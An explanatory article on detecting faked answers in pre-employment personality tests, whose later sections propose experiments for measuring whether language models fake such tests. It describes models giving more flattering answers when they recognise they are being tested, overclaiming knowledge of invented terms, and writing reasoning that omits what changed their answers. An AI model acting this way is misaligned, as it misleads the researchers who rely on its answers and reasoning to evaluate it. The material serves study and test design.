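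If p is the share of applicants who fake, h the share of fakers caught and f the share of honest people flagged, then

share of flagged applicants who are honest = (1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + ph]

The same index makes more false accusations where faking is rarer:

| Applicants who fake | Fakers flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged who are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 90 | 60% |
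| 20% | 120 | 80 | 40% |
| 30% | 180 | 70 | 28% |
| 40% | 240 | 60 | 20% |

An employer usually doesn't know which row applies. A stricter cutoff would flag fewer honest applicants but miss more fakers. If it caught 30% of the 300 fakers and flagged 2% of the honest applicants, only 14 of the 104 people flagged would be honest, but 210 fakers would get through.

In the original example, rejecting everyone flagged would reduce the share of fakers among the remaining applicants from 30% to 16%. But it would also reject 70 honest people, who may be among the best applicants, because honest people who score high on an impression management scale tend to be conscientious, agreeable and calm. It would be fairer to use a flag as a reason to check references or ask for examples in an interview.

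### Warning applicants

A warning before the test can discourage faking without accusing anyone. Moon, Daljeet and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Efficacy of Faking Warning Types in Preemployment Personality Tests*, pooled 34 results and found that warnings reduced faking by an average of 0.31 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.39). For comparison, Birkeland and colleagues found that applicants' conscientiousness scores were inflated by 0.45 standard deviations.

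Employers should probably expect an effect smaller than 0.31, because warnings worked least well in recruitment settings and with people who weren't university students. Results also varied so much that Moon and colleagues expect every type of warning to fail in some contexts.

Warnings were most effective when they targeted all three of applicants' ability, opportunity and motivation to fake, with an average effect of 0.36. Dwight and Donovan (2003) had earlier found that warnings had only a small effect on average, but worked better when they mentioned consequences as well as detection.

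An invented example shows why consequences matter. An honest applicant has a 10% chance of getting a job, and faking would double it to 20%. The employer uses the index from the previous example, which flags 60% of fakers and 10% of honest applicants. If nothing happens to people who are flagged, faking still doubles an applicant's chance. If the employer rejects them all, a faker's chance falls to 8% (20% × 0.4), below an honest applicant's 9% (10% × 0.9). But if applicants believe that the index catches only 30% of fakers, they will put a faker's chance at 14% and may still fake.

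A warning could work even if the index could not detect faking, as long as applicants believed it could. Psychologists have used this idea in the bogus pipeline technique, convincing participants that a device such as a lie detector will expose false answers. Lanz and colleagues note that such deception conflicts with the profession's ethical code. An employer who bluffs would face the same objection, and the warning would lose its effect if applicants found out.

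Warnings can also have side effects. Dunlop and colleagues, who count warnings among the methods of preventing faking, conclude that many of these methods involve practical or psychometric trade-offs. An honest applicant who really is always prepared may choose a more modest answer for fear of being flagged, which would lower the average score without making it more accurate. A faker may learn from the warning that the test contains traps. Robie and colleagues told people and ChatGPT that the assessment contained tools for detecting faking. They used this sentence as coaching, but it could equally have served as a warning.

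Lower scores alone therefore do not show that a warning has worked. As with the statistical models, researchers should also check whether the scores have become more accurate or predict performance better.

Researchers often promise volunteers privacy instead of threatening them, but a greater sense of privacy may do little by itself. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* pooled comparisons of computer and paper questionnaires to test whether people are more candid on a computer because it feels more private. The overall difference was 0.01. Computers may not have felt much more private than paper, though, so an explicit promise could still have an effect.

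### What the indices would measure in a model

Impression management items are about experiences that a language model hasn't had. If a model denies ever having stolen anything or driven too fast, its answers are true, and a high score could come entirely from such answers. If it admits to gossiping, it is probably imitating a person, which is no more honest than denying it.

Researchers could write items about faults that language models do have, such as "I have never given a user incorrect information." Almost any chatbot that agreed would be claiming an unlikely virtue, and researchers could check the claim against a record of its answers. A model might still agree with a false item because it describes itself inaccurately in general, not because it favors flattering statements. To separate these explanations, the test should also include unflattering statements that are just as false.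 A model that is only inaccurate should accept both kinds about equally often.

A researcher could use a persona to give the model a past it can lie about. For example, the persona could be a character who once stole from an employer. The researcher would ask the character about theft first in a neutral situation, then in a job application. If the character admits the theft only in the neutral situation, the model has changed a known fact to suit the situation. This would be much better evidence of faking than a high score on a general scale, though it would be evidence about how the model plays a character.

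Overclaiming questionnaires have a different problem. Language models sometimes describe things that don't exist, even when they have nothing to gain. A model may claim to know an invented theory simply because the name sounds plausible. The total number of false claims is therefore weak evidence of vanity, but a change in that number between prompts could be informative. Suppose a model claims to know 12% of invented professional terms in a neutral prompt and 30% when it is applying for a job. If its claims about invented villages stay at 12%, it is probably claiming knowledge that looks useful for an applicant. If both rise to 30%, the new prompt may just have made it less careful.

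The invented terms must also stay unpublished, or a model may learn that they are traps.

Robie and colleagues gave ChatGPT both of these indices, but only while it played a job applicant with instructions to impress. A researcher can't set a sensible cutoff without knowing how a model normally scores when it answers as itself.

No published experiments appear to use response times, person-fit statistics or either of the recent statistical models to detect faking by language models. Response times would be the least useful, because they depend on the hardware, the number of other users and the length of the output. The length of the reasoning that some models write before they answer is a closer equivalent to human thinking time. But a model may write more because an item is ambiguous, and there is no evidence yet that faking makes its reasoning longer or shorter.

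Person-fit statistics based on human answers would flag many models for the wrong reason. Meyer and colleagues found that models that agree more with forward-keyed items also tend to agree more with reverse-keyed ones. A statistic calibrated to human consistency would rate this pattern as very unlikely, whether or not the model was trying to look good. Norms based on models would be better, but models from the same developer may be too similar to count as independent respondents.

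The nominal response model needs at least several hundred respondents. Researchers could supply these by having a language model answer as different personas, but it is less clear why they would need the method. Psychologists developed such methods because an applicant normally answers only once, in the situation that tempts them to fake. Researchers can give a language model the same items with and without the temptation and measure the difference directly.

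### Warnings as part of the prompt

A warning works on job applicants because they fear losing the job, but for a language model it is just more text that may change the answers. The warning could lead the model to portray a careful and honest applicant. It could also backfire by making it more obvious that the model is being tested, since the models that Salecha and colleagues tested gave more flattering answers when the prompt said they were completing a personality survey.

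Telling ChatGPT about the detection tools doesn't seem to have made it more honest in general, since only its overclaiming fell noticeably.

To find out whether the threatened consequence matters, researchers could compare four versions of the same prompt:

| Added sentence | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A neutral sentence of the same length | The effect of a longer prompt |
| "Please answer honestly" | The effect of asking for honesty |
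| "This test can detect faking" | The effect of mentioning detection |
| "This test can detect faking, and we reject applicants who fake" | The added effect of a consequence |

If the last two versions gave the same result, the threatened consequence made no difference. If the last one lowered the scores further, the model responded to the threat, though perhaps only by imitating how a human applicant would respond.

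Researchers should also test prompts with and without a promise of privacy, like the one in Popa and colleagues' baseline prompt, before they treat answers given under that promise as more honest.

### Repetition, wording and readable reasoning

With language models, easy retesting makes up for some of these problems. Unlike a job applicant, a model can take a test 200 times with no memory of the earlier attempts. Suppose a model's conscientiousness score varies between fresh sessions with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With one neutral session and one job-application session, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 0.28, which is too large to detect a real shift of 0.1. With 100 sessions of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the average scores is 0.2 × √(2/100), or 0.028, and the same shift is easy to detect.

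Repetition reduces random error, but it doesn't prevent all false accusations. If a researcher uses the usual 5% significance threshold to test 60 models that don't fake, about three will seem to have shifted. Repeating the experiment with new sessions and new wording would expose most of these errors.

Researchers can also change only one word of a prompt, replacing "bookkeeper" with "receptionist" or a virtue with a neutral habit, and see whether the model's answer changes. With people, they would need separate groups or have to hope that participants didn't notice the change.

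Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and psychologists have tried to get something similar from people. In a 2007 study described in *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, Robie and colleagues had people think aloud while they took a personality test with something at stake. Some considered only what they were really like, some considered only what an ideal applicant would say, and others considered both. The mixture model is meant to infer these same three strategies from answers and response times.

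A model's reasoning could show the strategy just as plainly. The model might write that the employer wants someone organised and choose the top answer for that reason, or identify an item about never gossiping as a trap and admit to a small fault. But reasoning that mentions neither the employer nor a trap doesn't prove that the answer is honest, because a model may not write down everything that influences it. Researchers can check for omissions by comparing the reasoning with the effect of the prompt. If conscientiousness scores rise whenever a job is at stake but the reasoning never mentions the job, the reasoning has left out something that changed the answers.
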